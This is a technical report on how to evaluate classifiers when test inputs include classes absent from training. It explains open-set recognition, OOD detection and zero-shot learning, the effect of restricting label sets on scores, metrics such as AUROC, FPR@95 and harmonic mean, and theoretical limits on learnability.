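# Evaluating classifiers on classes they were not trained on

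## Seen classes, unseen classes and three ways to restrict a test

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a medical scan, to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers usually build one by collecting examples, labelling each with its class and adjusting the program until its answers match the labels. They then estimate its accuracy on labelled examples that they kept out of training. This procedure relies on the closed-world assumption that later inputs will resemble the training data and belong to a class on the list. The assumption often fails in practice because new diseases emerge, shops add new kinds of product, and people write in languages for which the developers had no data.

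Suppose a classifier for wildlife cameras is trained on photographs of ten species, including the red fox, the badger and the roe deer, and is then given a photograph of a raccoon dog. The ten species are *seen classes*, which means that the training data contained labelled examples of them. The raccoon dog belongs to an *unseen class*, one that occurs in testing or use but had no labelled examples in training. The classifier has no output for "raccoon dog", so unless its designers added an output for "none of these", it mislabels the animal as one of the ten species.

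Developers may have information about a class even when they have no labelled examples of it. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) separates classes for which developers have at least a description, such as a list of attributes, from classes about which they have no information. It puts material collected only as counter-examples, such as pictures of empty background, in a separate category. Developers can label this material "other", but nobody can gather examples of everything that a classifier might encounter. When a model has been pretrained on large web collections, it is often hard to establish whether a class was unseen.

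### From scores to a forced choice

Most classifiers compute a score for every class and return the class with the highest one. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, describe the field's standard tools as "selecting the most likely class from a closed set". Neural networks usually turn the scores into probabilities first, by means of the softmax function. If zᵢ is the score of class i and there are n classes, then

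pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The sum in the denominator runs over the *candidate label set*, the list of answers the classifier may choose from in a given test. The probabilities over that list add up to 1 for any input.

For example, suppose the classifier gives the photograph of the raccoon dog a score of 2 for "badger" and 0 for each of the other nine species. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the badger's probability is 7.39 / 16.39, or 0.45. If an evaluator cuts the list to badger and fox, the badger's probability rises to 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. If the evaluator instead adds "raccoon dog" as an eleventh label and the photograph scores 3 for it, the badger's probability falls to 0.20 and the raccoon dog's is 0.55. The photograph and its badger score are the same in all three cases. Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the listed labels, so a reader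 needs the list to interpret any label's probability.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Subtracting 10 from every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. An image that matches none of the listed classes can therefore still get a high probability for the class with the highest score. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015), for example, a network labels a picture of a fish from outside the training classes as a hammerhead shark and a picture of rocks as a baseball.

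In a conventional image classifier, the developers fix the list of classes at training time. Other models take the list as an input. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with text. The user supplies a phrase for each class name, such as "a photo of a badger", and the model converts the image and the phrases into vectors. It then uses the cosine similarity between the image and each phrase as the score in the softmax formula (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022, *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*). The user can add a class by supplying another phrase, without retraining the model.

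In practice, users divide the similarities by a small constant, the temperature, before applying the exponential. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) uses a temperature of 0.01, at which a lead of 0.01 in cosine similarity multiplies a label's weight by about 2.7. The paper also describes detectors that exploit the dependence on the list by adding "negative" labels, names of things outside the classes of interest, to the denominator only. These detectors treat an image as foreign when too small a share of its total similarity falls on the real class names.

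### New classes, new appearances and new subtypes

An input can differ from the training data without belonging to a new class. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats a data set as a sample from a joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. Under *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but the relation between an input and its label stays the same, as when a fox is photographed in infrared. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes this unchanged relation in its definition. *Semantic shift* is the arrival of new classes, such as the raccoon dog, which changes both P(Y) and P(X). P(Y) can also change without a new class, for example in a spring with many fox cubs, so semantic shift requires that the correct label be missing from the classifier's list of classes.

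The two kinds of shift normally call for opposite responses. The classifier should still return "fox" for the infrared picture but no species name for the raccoon dog. But Yang and colleagues point to high-risk uses, such as medical image classification, where developers may want the system to reject any input that deviates from the training data, even if it belongs to a class the system was trained on.

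Both shifts can occur together, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) therefore treats them as separate axes. Its example is a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then shown pictures from Places, a collection of scenes. Mixing the two shifts can make test results misleading. If every raccoon dog in a test were photographed with a different make of camera from the other animals, a program could pick out those pictures by their image grain and get credit for detecting a new species. Rozumnyi and colleagues raise this worry about benchmarks that take their unseen-class images from other sources.

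An *unseen subtype* is a new kind of example within a class that the classifier already has. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests, for example, whether a model that learned "dog" from poodles and terriers will recognize a Dalmatian as a dog. It groups ImageNet's classes into broader ones, randomly splits the original classes in each group into two sets with no overlap, and uses one set for training and the other for testing. The possible answers are therefore the same in training and testing, but the kinds of example behind each answer differ.

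Refusing to classify an input is a mistake if the input belongs to an unseen subtype, but the right response if it belongs to an unseen class. The label list determines which case applies. A Dalmatian is an unseen subtype for a classifier that answers "dog" and an unseen class for one that names breeds. A new style of attack on a chatbot is an unseen subtype for a filter whose only labels are "harmless" and "malicious", but an unseen class for a filter meant to name the attack.

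### Three ways to restrict a test

A *restricted evaluation* is a test that leaves out some of the inputs or candidate labels that real use would include. Evaluators do this in three ways, and each way measures something different.

**(a) Removing test inputs from unseen classes.** A company discards test photographs of anything outside its mushroom app's catalogue of 200 species, then tests the app on the rest. The share that the app identifies correctly is its *closed-set accuracy*. This figure doesn't measure how the app responds when a user photographs a poisonous species that isn't in the catalogue.

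Geng and colleagues measure how far a test departs from the closed case by its openness, defined as 1 − √(2R / (R + E)), where R is the number of classes in training and E the number in testing, seen and unseen together. With ten species in training and eleven in testing, openness is about 0.02. With twenty in testing, it is about 0.18. Removing all unseen-class inputs brings it to zero. The formula doesn't account for how often each class occurs, so the eleven-species test still has an openness of about 0.02 if raccoon dogs make up half the photographs.

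**(b) Shortening the candidate label set.** Suppose a bird app asks for the user's county and the month, then offers only the thirty species on the local list. A test on that list shows whether the app can tell those thirty species apart, given that the bird is one of them. This is a sensible test if the app will use the same list in practice. If the app will have to choose among every bird species in the world, the test is easier than the task it will actually perform.

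In *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016) use a notation that separates the classes the inputs come from and the labels the classifier can choose. S stands for the seen classes, U for the unseen classes and T for both together. A(U→T) is the accuracy on inputs from unseen classes when every label is available, and A(U→U) is the accuracy on the same inputs when only the unseen classes' labels are available. Because the inputs are the same, any difference between the two accuracies comes from the set of available labels. Ren and colleagues apply the same principle in one of their tests, scoring a fixed set of images first against the names of those images' own classes, then against a longer list that includes names matching none of the images. In another test, they add images and names together, which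 is closer to how a product expands but mixes the effect of a longer list with the effect of new images.

**(c) Removing inputs the classifier declines.** A postal sorting machine passes envelopes it cannot read to a clerk, and the operator counts errors only among the envelopes the machine sorted. The operator can use this error rate to judge how far to trust the machine when it does sort an envelope. Judging how much work the machine saves also requires the *answer rate*, the share of inputs the classifier answers.

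*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system as a predictor, which proposes an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to release it. A simple rejector rejects an input when the highest class probability is below a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more inputs, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) plots error rate against reject rate to show the resulting trade-off. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to reject an input. In *ambiguity rejection*, the model cannot reliably tell which answer is right, for instance when a blurred animal could be a fox or a small deer. In *novelty rejection*, the input is too unlike anything in the training data.

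The probability threshold mainly filters out ambiguous inputs. Bendale and Boult (2015) treat it as a way to reject uncertain predictions, which they distinguish from rejecting unknown classes. If the classifier assigns the raccoon dog a probability of 0.88 for "badger", the input passes the threshold and stays in the score as an error. Dropping declined inputs therefore can't replace dropping unseen-class inputs. An evaluator who drops unseen classes needs the true labels and removes the same inputs for every classifier. If the evaluator instead drops whatever each classifier declines, different classifiers are scored on different inputs.

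### Four tasks with similar names

Several research fields study what a system should do with the raccoon dog, and their names are easy to mix up.

| Task | Classes among the test inputs | Right response to the raccoon dog |
|---|---|---|
| Open-set recognition | Seen and unseen | "Unknown", while still naming the ten seen species correctly |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection | Seen and unseen | A flag that the input comes from outside the training classes |
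| Zero-shot learning | Unseen only | "Raccoon dog", chosen from the names of unseen classes |
| Generalized zero-shot learning | Seen and unseen | "Raccoon dog", chosen from the names of all classes |

*Open-set recognition* and *OOD detection* overlap so much that Yang and colleagues call them generally interchangeable for classification. In principle, OOD detection could cover any departure from the training data, including covariate shift, but most work is about detecting new classes, and this report uses the term in that sense unless otherwise noted. Yang and colleagues also expect an OOD detector to preserve accuracy on seen classes.

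The differences they list are largely matters of custom. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split one data set by class, for example training on six of the ten handwritten digits and holding back the other four. Researchers in OOD detection usually take the unseen classes from another data set, which can cause the camera problem described above. They also more readily train on extra examples of outliers, and they apply their methods to a wider range of tasks. A later survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), gives the benchmark set-up as the main difference. Both tasks differ from traditional classification with a reject option, where, as Geng and colleagues stress, every test input still belongs to a seen class.

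In *zero-shot learning*, the system has to name a class for which it had no labelled examples, not just refuse the input, and it can do so only with outside information. In the methods that Chao and colleagues examine, each class has a vector that lists its attributes or represents the meaning of its name. A method learns from the seen classes how these vectors relate to images, and can then compute a score for "raccoon dog" using only that animal's vector. In the conventional test, every input comes from an unseen class and the list contains only unseen classes, which is the A(U→U) of the notation above. Chao and colleagues object that the seen classes are often the most common ones in the world, so a system in use will keep receiving inputs from them.

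Their remedy is *generalized zero-shot learning*, in which the test includes inputs from both groups and the system chooses among all the names. The system must still choose a name from the list. Once "raccoon dog" is on the list, it can name the eleventh species, but it will give one of the eleven names to a twelfth species that nobody described.

### Two senses of "fair"

Evaluators often defend a restricted test as the fair one, and the word has two meanings that can conflict.

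A test can be *fair between the classifiers compared*. Suppose one wildlife classifier outputs ten species and another outputs fifty, including the same ten. On photographs of the shared ten, the larger model can also answer wrongly with any of the other forty. Restricting it to the shared ten shows which model separates those species better, although nobody would run the larger model that way. On photographs of all fifty species, the smaller model can output only ten of the fifty classes, a *class coverage* of 20 percent, and it must fail on the rest. A park that has all fifty species may still find this comparison more useful. Which test is fair therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants to compare the models' skill on the classes they share or their usefulness for a particular job.

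A test can also be *fair to the people whose inputs it covers*. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) use the term representation bias for training and test data that under-represent part of the population the system will be used on, so that it works less well for that part. Their example is smartphone app data, which can under-represent older and lower-income people. They write that evaluation bias can arise when the test or benchmark data do not represent the parts of that population equally. One family of fairness criteria they describe requires equal accuracy or equal error rates across groups, but an evaluator cannot compute these for a group whose inputs the test left out.

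Nobody is wronged in the raccoon dog example, but people can be when classes correspond to groups of people, as languages do. Suppose an evaluator compares two programs that identify the language of a message, and tests them only on messages in languages that both can output. The comparison may treat the programs equally, but the score leaves out speakers of every other language. Putting their messages back would count those speakers, but it would also mark a program down for languages its developers never claimed to support. A writer who calls either version fair should say whether it is fair to the programs or to the speakers.

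## What restriction does to a score, and the measures in use

Simple arithmetic gives the effect of leaving unseen classes out of a test. Let u be the *unseen share*, the fraction of test inputs that belong to unseen classes. Inputs from seen classes make up the other 1 − u, and each group counts towards the total in proportion to its size:

overall accuracy = (1 − u) × accuracy on seen classes + u × accuracy on unseen classes

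A forced-choice classifier always returns one of its training classes. When an input belongs to an unseen class, the correct response is to reject it or to name its class, depending on the task, and the classifier can do neither. Its accuracy on unseen classes is therefore zero, and its overall accuracy cannot exceed 1 − u, where u is the fraction of inputs from unseen classes. For example, if a fifth of a wildlife camera's photographs show species for which the classifier has no label, it gets at most 80% of the photographs right, even if it never confuses two species it knows.

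Subtracting overall accuracy from accuracy on seen classes gives the number of points that a system gains when an evaluator removes the unseen-class inputs:

gain = u × (accuracy on seen classes − accuracy on unseen classes)

For a forced-choice classifier, the gain is u times its closed-set accuracy. A system that rejects nearly everything has a negative gain, because the unseen-class inputs being removed are the ones it handles best.

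### Five scores for one classifier

Suppose an evaluator tests the wildlife classifier on 1,000 photographs, 800 of the ten seen species and 200 of other animals. When the classifier has to answer every time, it names 720 of the 800 correctly and 80 incorrectly. With a confidence threshold, it accepts 640 of its correct answers, 40 of its errors on seen species and 80 of the unseen animals, and rejects everything else. Five different scores can be calculated from these counts.

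| Score | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 94.1% | 640 / 680 | If the animal is one of the ten species and the classifier accepts the photograph, how often is the name right? |
| 90% | 720 / 800 | How well does the classifier tell the ten species apart when it must answer? |
| 84.2% | 640 / 760 | When the system releases a name, how often is the name right? |
| 76% | (640 + 120) / 1,000 | How often does the system respond correctly, if rejecting an unseen animal counts as correct? |
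| 72% | 720 / 1,000 | How often would the system be right if it named every photograph? |

The 94.1% figure excludes both the unseen animals and the photographs that the classifier declined. A ranger who reads the names as they come in will find 84.2% of them correct, because the ranger cannot exclude the unseen animals without already knowing what they are. The answer rate is 760 out of 1,000, which by coincidence is also 76%. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among answered inputs against the answer rate.

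Three of the five scores depend on the unseen share, and whoever assembles the test chooses that share. In the next table, the classifier's behaviour within each group stays fixed and only the unseen share changes.

| Unseen share | Forced choice, all inputs | With the threshold, all inputs | With the threshold, accepted inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 80% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 72% | 76% | 84.2% |
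| 50% | 45% | 70% | 64% |

With no unseen animals in the test, the threshold appears to do harm because it lowers overall accuracy by ten points. With 20% unseen animals, it raises overall accuracy by four points. The versions with and without the threshold tie when one photograph in seven shows an unseen animal, so a tester can make either version score higher by changing the share of unseen animals. A program that rejects every photograph has an overall accuracy of u, the share of unseen animals, so it scores 90% when nine photographs in ten show unseen animals.

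Real results follow the same arithmetic. In *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognize individual radio transmitters by their signals. In one experiment, they left three of six transmitters out of training and compared ways of measuring a signal's distance from the known ones. With cosine distance, the system scored 93.4% on known transmitters, 44.4% on unseen ones and 68.9% overall, which is what the identity gives for an unseen share of one half. With a combination of cosine and Euclidean distance, the corresponding scores were 93.5%, 93.4% and 93.4%. If only a tenth of the signals had come from unseen transmitters, the overall scores would have been 88.5% and 93.5%, and the gap between the two versions would have shrunk from about 25 points to 5. Because Wang and colleagues report all three accuracies, a reader can recalculate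 the total for another mix, which the overall figure alone wouldn't allow.

### AUROC and FPR@95

AUROC evaluates a system's confidence score, such as the highest softmax probability, without fixing a threshold for rejection. It is the probability that a randomly chosen seen-class input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen-class input. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, count a tie as half:

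AUROC = P(seen score > unseen score) + ½ × P(seen score = unseen score)

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the share of pairs of one seen and one unseen input in which the seen input scores higher. Suppose three photographs of seen species score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two photographs of unseen species score 0.7 and 0.3. The seen photograph scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. The curve plots the share of seen inputs accepted against the share of unseen inputs accepted as the threshold moves.

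Fang and colleagues note that AUROC depends only on how the scores are distributed within each group, not on the unseen share. Doubling the number of raccoon dog photographs leaves its expected value unchanged, but replacing them with photographs of fish may change it greatly, since a fish looks less like any of the ten species.

AUROC also does not depend on whether the classifier names seen inputs correctly. If all three seen photographs in the example show foxes and the classifier calls all three badgers, AUROC is still 5/6. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) make this objection in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* and want a final test to include accuracy on the seen classes. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) add in *GHOST* that AUROC combines all possible thresholds, whereas a working system uses one.

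FPR@95 is the share of unseen-class inputs that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of seen-class inputs. In the five-photograph example, reaching 95% requires accepting all three seen photographs, so the threshold can be at most 0.4. At 0.4, the system also accepts one of the two unseen photographs, the one with a score of 0.7, so FPR@95 is 50%. In the 1,000-photograph example, the threshold accepts 680 of the 800 seen photographs, or 85%, and 40% of the unseen ones. Reaching 95% would require a lower threshold, which would accept at least as many unseen photographs, so FPR@95 is at least 40%.

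Two detectors can have the same AUROC and very different values of FPR@95. Suppose detector A scores 90% of seen inputs above every unseen input and the other 10% below every unseen input. Its AUROC is 0.90. Accepting 95% of seen inputs requires a threshold below every unseen input's score, so its FPR@95 is 100%. Detector B scores 10% of unseen inputs above every seen input and the other 90% below every seen input. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but its FPR@95 is 10%.

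The name FPR@95 can also mislead, because "false positive" depends on which answer a paper treats as positive. Here a positive is an accepted input. If a paper treats "unseen" as positive, FPR@95 is the share of seen inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unseen ones. Under that definition, detector A scores 10% and detector B scores 100%, the reverse of their results above. Under either definition, FPR@95, like AUROC, counts an accepted fox as a success even if the classifier labels it a badger.

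### The open-set classification rate curve

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, introduced a curve that does take the names into account. For each threshold, it plots two rates:

correct classification rate = seen inputs both accepted and correctly named / all seen inputs

false positive rate = unseen inputs accepted / all unseen inputs

The 1,000-photograph example gives a correct classification rate of 640 / 800, or 80%, at a false positive rate of 80 / 200, or 40%. At the same threshold, the true positive rate on the ROC curve is 85%, because it also counts the 40 misnamed photographs that the classifier accepted. If the threshold is low enough to accept everything, the correct classification rate equals the closed-set accuracy, 90%, and the false positive rate is 100%. The area under the curve of correct classification rate against false positive rate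 therefore can't exceed 0.90 for this classifier, however well it separates seen from unseen animals.

Each rate has its own denominator, so the curve does not shift with the unseen share. An operator who can estimate that share can use it to calculate overall accuracy from a point on the curve. At (40%, 80%) with u = 0.2, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%, as found above. The operator cannot recover the ranger's figure of 84.2% from the same point, because the curve doesn't show how many misnamed seen inputs the system accepted.

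*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers now use the curve widely, but many papers reduce it to one number without saying how they computed it. Bisgin and colleagues assume the number is the area under the curve. Rabinowitz and colleagues use it too, but warn that it shares many of AUROC's problems. A park that can tolerate accepting 5% of unseen animals should compare classifiers at 5%, where the one with the larger area may be worse.

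A single point can also hide large differences between classes. If the 800 seen photographs are split equally among ten species, a rate of 80% could mean that the system accepts and correctly names every photograph of eight species and none of the other two. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore compute the correct classification rate for each class at a shared threshold, then report the mean, the variance and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In their tests on ImageNet classifiers, accuracy varied more between classes at thresholds that rejected more unknown images. They describe this as a question of fairness, which in the terms used earlier is fairness to the people whose inputs the test covers. They say that fairness is not a major concern for ImageNet, which they treat as a stand-in for systems where it would be.

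Some papers instead use macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a label's uses that are correct) and recall (the share of a class's inputs that get its label). Macro-F1 averages F1 over the K seen classes and one extra class, "unknown". Palechor and colleagues object that researchers usually compute it with a separate threshold for each class, so one photograph can count as a fox, a badger and an unknown at once. Researchers also often tune those thresholds on the test set and report the best result. Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight, so with ten seen species, "unknown" has one eleventh of the weight whether unseen animals make up 1% or 90% of the photographs. A macro-average also depends on whether the evaluator scores classes that the classifier cannot output as zero or leaves them out.

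### Openness

Openness describes a test and not a classifier, and papers use the word for different quantities. The formula given earlier is 1 − √(2R / (R + E)), for R training classes and E testing classes. Wang and colleagues use an older version that they credit to Scheirer and others, who published it in 2013:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (target classes + testing classes))

The two formulas agree if the target classes, which are the ones the system is supposed to recognize, are the same as the training classes. Dhifli and Diallo (2016), in *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe*, drop the square root and divide the number of unseen classes by the total number of classes.

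For a test with ten seen species and ten unseen ones, the formula with R and E gives 0.18. The older version also gives 0.18 if the evaluator counts only the ten seen species as targets, but 0.29 if all twenty count. Dhifli and Diallo's ratio is 0.50. If a paper reports "openness 0.3" without a formula, readers therefore cannot tell how many unseen classes the test contained. All three formulas ignore how often each class occurs, so openness cannot replace u in the accuracy identity.

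### Measures for systems that can name unseen classes

A system for generalized zero-shot learning has one naming accuracy on seen classes and another on unseen ones. Researchers often combine the two in a harmonic mean:

H = 2 × seen accuracy × unseen accuracy / (seen accuracy + unseen accuracy)

With 80% on seen classes and 20% on unseen ones, the harmonic mean H is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 32%, while the ordinary average is 50%. H stays close to the lower score and is zero if either score is zero, so a system cannot get a good result by ignoring the unseen classes.

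H weights seen and unseen classes equally, regardless of how often they occur. A system with 80% accuracy on seen classes and 20% on unseen ones has an H of 32%, as does a system with 32% on both. If unseen classes supply one input in a hundred, the first system gets 79.4% of all inputs right and the second gets 32%. Reversing the first system's two accuracies leaves H at 32% but lowers its overall accuracy to 20.6%. Readers need the accuracies on both seen and unseen classes to tell these systems apart.

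H also depends on how strongly the system favours seen-class names, which developers can adjust without retraining. Chao and colleagues subtract a constant from the score of every seen class before the system picks a name. As the constant grows, the system chooses unseen-class names more often, so unseen-class accuracy rises and seen-class accuracy falls. Plotting one accuracy against the other for every value of the constant gives the seen-unseen curve, and the area under it summarizes the trade-off.

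Suppose the system in the example starts at 80% on seen classes and 20% on unseen ones. A moderate constant changes these to 60% and 45%, which raises H from 32% to 51%. A very large constant rules out every seen-class name and gives 0% and 60%, while a large negative constant rules out every unseen-class name and gives 90% and 0%. Joining these four points with straight lines gives an area of 0.39. The 90% and 60% at the ends of the curve are A(S→S) and A(U→U), which are measured with a shortened label set. The area can't exceed their product, 0.54. It allows a comparison that doesn't depend on the choice of constant, but it doesn't measure how the system performs at the one constant a user runs it with.

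### Rare classes and false alarms

Precision depends on how common a class is, and a low false positive rate does not guarantee high precision. Let π be the share of inputs that belong to the class of interest, t the share of those inputs that the system correctly labels, and f the share of all other inputs that it wrongly gives the same label. Out of all inputs, a fraction πt are correct uses of the label and (1 − π)f are false alarms, so

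precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a detector flags 90% of raccoon dogs as unknown and wrongly flags 1% of the other animals. If half the test photographs show raccoon dogs, its precision is 0.45 / 0.455, or 99%. In a forest where one photograph in a thousand shows a raccoon dog, 10,000 photographs contain 10 raccoon dogs. The detector flags 9 of them and about 100 other animals, so its precision is about 8%. To make half of its alarms correct, it would have to cut its false positive rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

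FPR@95 uses a much looser threshold than that. It accepts 95% of seen inputs and flags the other 5%, which in the same forest produces about 500 false alarms for every 10 raccoon dogs. Even a detector with a perfect FPR@95 of 0%, which catches every raccoon dog, has a precision of 2% at this threshold. FPR@95 is still useful for comparing detectors, but a ranger who has to check every alarm would probably choose another threshold.

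Unseen inputs can also greatly reduce the precision of a rare class that the classifier was trained on. Suppose wildcats are one of the ten seen species and appear in 10 of 10,000 photographs, while 2,000 photographs show unseen animals. The classifier finds all 10 wildcats and never confuses them with another seen species, but it labels 1% of the unseen animals "wildcat". These 20 false positives reduce wildcat precision to 10 / 30, or 33%. An evaluator who removes the unseen animals will report a precision of 100%.

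### What theory rules out

All of these measures need a sample of unseen-class inputs, and results on one sample may not carry over to another. *GradPCA* (2025) includes a theorem showing that for any detector and any fixed distribution of seen inputs, there is a distribution of unseen inputs on which the detector does no better than random guessing. To see why, suppose half the inputs are unseen, and all of those come from the region that the detector accepts. The detector gets every unseen input wrong, so it is right at most half the time. If the detector accepts nothing, it gets every seen input wrong and is again right half the time.

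That theorem concerns an existing detector. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask whether a training procedure could produce a good detector from seen-class examples alone. They model the test data as a mixture of seen and unseen classes in an unknown proportion, as in the accuracy identity, and measure average error, or risk. They call detection *learnable* if some procedure approaches the lowest risk available to its family of rules as training examples accumulate. The same procedure must do so for every pair of seen and unseen distributions under consideration.

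If every pair is allowed, detection is not learnable, because seen and unseen classes can overlap. For example, some blurred photographs could equally well show a fox or a raccoon dog. The best rule accepts these photographs as foxes when raccoon dogs are rare and rejects them when raccoon dogs are common. The training data contain only seen species and don't show how common unseen ones are, so the procedure must choose one rule for both situations. This result holds for any family of rules that offers more than one way to divide inputs into accepted and rejected.

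Ordinary classification is learnable when the set of rules has a finite VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can divide in every possible way. Fang and colleagues show that this is not enough for OOD detection, even without overlap, meaning that no input could come from both a seen and an unseen class. Their result assumes that for every input, some rule rejects it, and that there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital photographs of a fixed size is finite, but far too large for a training set to cover.

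The 2024 paper extends the analysis to AUROC, where the unknown share of unseen inputs is no longer a difficulty. The impossibility result still holds when every pair of distributions is allowed and, under similar conditions, when seen and unseen inputs do not overlap. A procedure trained only on foxes and badgers still has no way to determine which unseen animals it should rank below them.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result and find conditions under which detection is learnable. They distinguish *uniform* learnability, where one training-set size is enough for every pair of distributions, from *non-uniform* learnability, where the required size may depend on the pair. Without overlap, detection can fail to be learnable in either sense, even if the procedure may choose any rule, because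 any finite training set is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions. A detector must reject most seen inputs to guard against all of these pairs, and otherwise it may accept many unseen inputs.

They also show that, for an unseen share of α, no procedure can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every non-overlapping pair. At a share of 20%, that bound is 16%. A program that accepts everything has an error of 20%, so in the worst case training helps little. Their proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is uniformly learnable whenever ordinary classification with a family of rules is learnable and some rule in that family separates seen from unseen perfectly. The counterexample is a family with a VC dimension of only 1, in which each rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one.

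Stronger assumptions about the data make detection possible:

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Seen and unseen inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the seen inputs lie in a region of known maximum width |
| No overlap, and one of the two distributions has a suitably smooth density | Yes | Yes, under the same limit on width |
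| No overlap, and the seen inputs fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| As in the previous row, and the seen inputs have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

A detector can succeed when every unseen input is known to be more than a distance τ from every seen input. It can accept everything within τ of a training example, so it never accepts an unseen input, and it accepts nearly all seen inputs as training examples accumulate. Knowing that the region of seen inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, is less helpful, because if nearly all seen inputs lie on the edge of a disc, a polygon drawn through any finite number of them misses almost the entire edge.

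These theorems concern the worst case over a set of distributions, so they do not contradict a high AUROC on a particular benchmark. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a gap between the two groups. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images when the unseen classes differ clearly from the seen ones in both meaning and style, but they conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. A detector's published score is therefore evidence about unseen classes like those in the test, so readers need to know which classes the test used.

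### Why no sample covers every unseen class

Developers who train an extra "background" class on counter-examples assume that the few they can collect represent everything outside the known classes. Dhamija and colleagues, who treat the set of unseen classes as infinite, argue that this assumption holds by construction for most academic data sets, such as the object-detection sets PASCAL and MS-COCO. It need not hold in the real world, where the variety of things to reject is nearly endless. Dhifli and Diallo make a similar objection to representing all negatives with a small sample.

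Experiments support this. Bisgin and colleagues found that most methods they tested worked well on counter-example classes from training but tended to do poorly on new classes. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) reports that detectors of its time approached random guessing as the tests moved to realistic, high-dimensional images. That finding predates today's large pretrained models, so it is weak evidence about current detectors, but it shows how poorly results on simple images can carry over to realistic ones.

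A larger test helps only if it adds the right kind of variety. In the 1,000-photograph example, the classifier accepts 80 of 200 unseen animals. If the 200 photographs are a random sample from a fixed population, the usual 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points either side of 40%. But suppose they show only four species, with 50 photographs of each, and the classifier accepts 0%, 10%, 50% and 100% of them. More photographs of these four species would make the 40% average more precise but wouldn't show how often the classifier would accept a fifth. A random sample of what the park's cameras record would contain unseen species in their real proportions, so it would support an estimate for that park until other species arrive or the mix changes.

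## Experiments that change only the list of allowed answers

An evaluator can isolate the effect of shortening the list of candidate labels by running the same classifier on the same inputs, once with the longer list and once with the shorter one.

For many classifiers, adding labels to the list can only lower accuracy on a fixed set of inputs or leave it unchanged, provided the right label for each input is already on the list. This holds when the classifier scores each label separately and returns the one with the highest score, because a new label can displace a right answer but can't correct a wrong one. A photograph that scores 0.61 for "badger" and 0.55 for "fox" is labeled "badger" unless an added label scores above 0.61. The experiment measures how far accuracy falls as the list grows.

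### The collapse in zero-shot learning

Until about 2016, researchers in zero-shot learning nearly always used the conventional test, which includes only unseen classes. Chao and colleagues trace this practice to 2009 work by Christoph Lampert and others. Chao's group took five existing methods and added the names of the seen classes to the list of allowed answers.

One of the data sets, Animals with Attributes (AwA), has 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, split into 40 seen classes and 10 unseen classes. A fifth of the seen-class images were held back for testing. The table gives accuracy on AwA in percent.

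| Method | Unseen animals, 10 unseen names allowed | Unseen animals, all 50 names allowed | Seen animals, 40 seen names allowed | Seen animals, all 50 names allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 51.1 | 2.4 | 78.5 | 77.9 |
| IAP | 56.3 | 1.7 | 77.3 | 76.8 |
| ConSE | 63.7 | 9.5 | 76.9 | 75.9 |
| SynC, one-versus-other | 70.1 | 0.3 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| SynC, structured | 73.4 | 0.4 | 81.0 | 81.0 |

Picking one of the fifty names at random would identify 2% of the unseen animals correctly, and three of the five methods did worse. The ranking of the methods also changed. Both versions of SynC, which builds a classifier for each unseen class from parts learned from the seen ones, beat ConSE on the short list but did much worse than ConSE on the long one.

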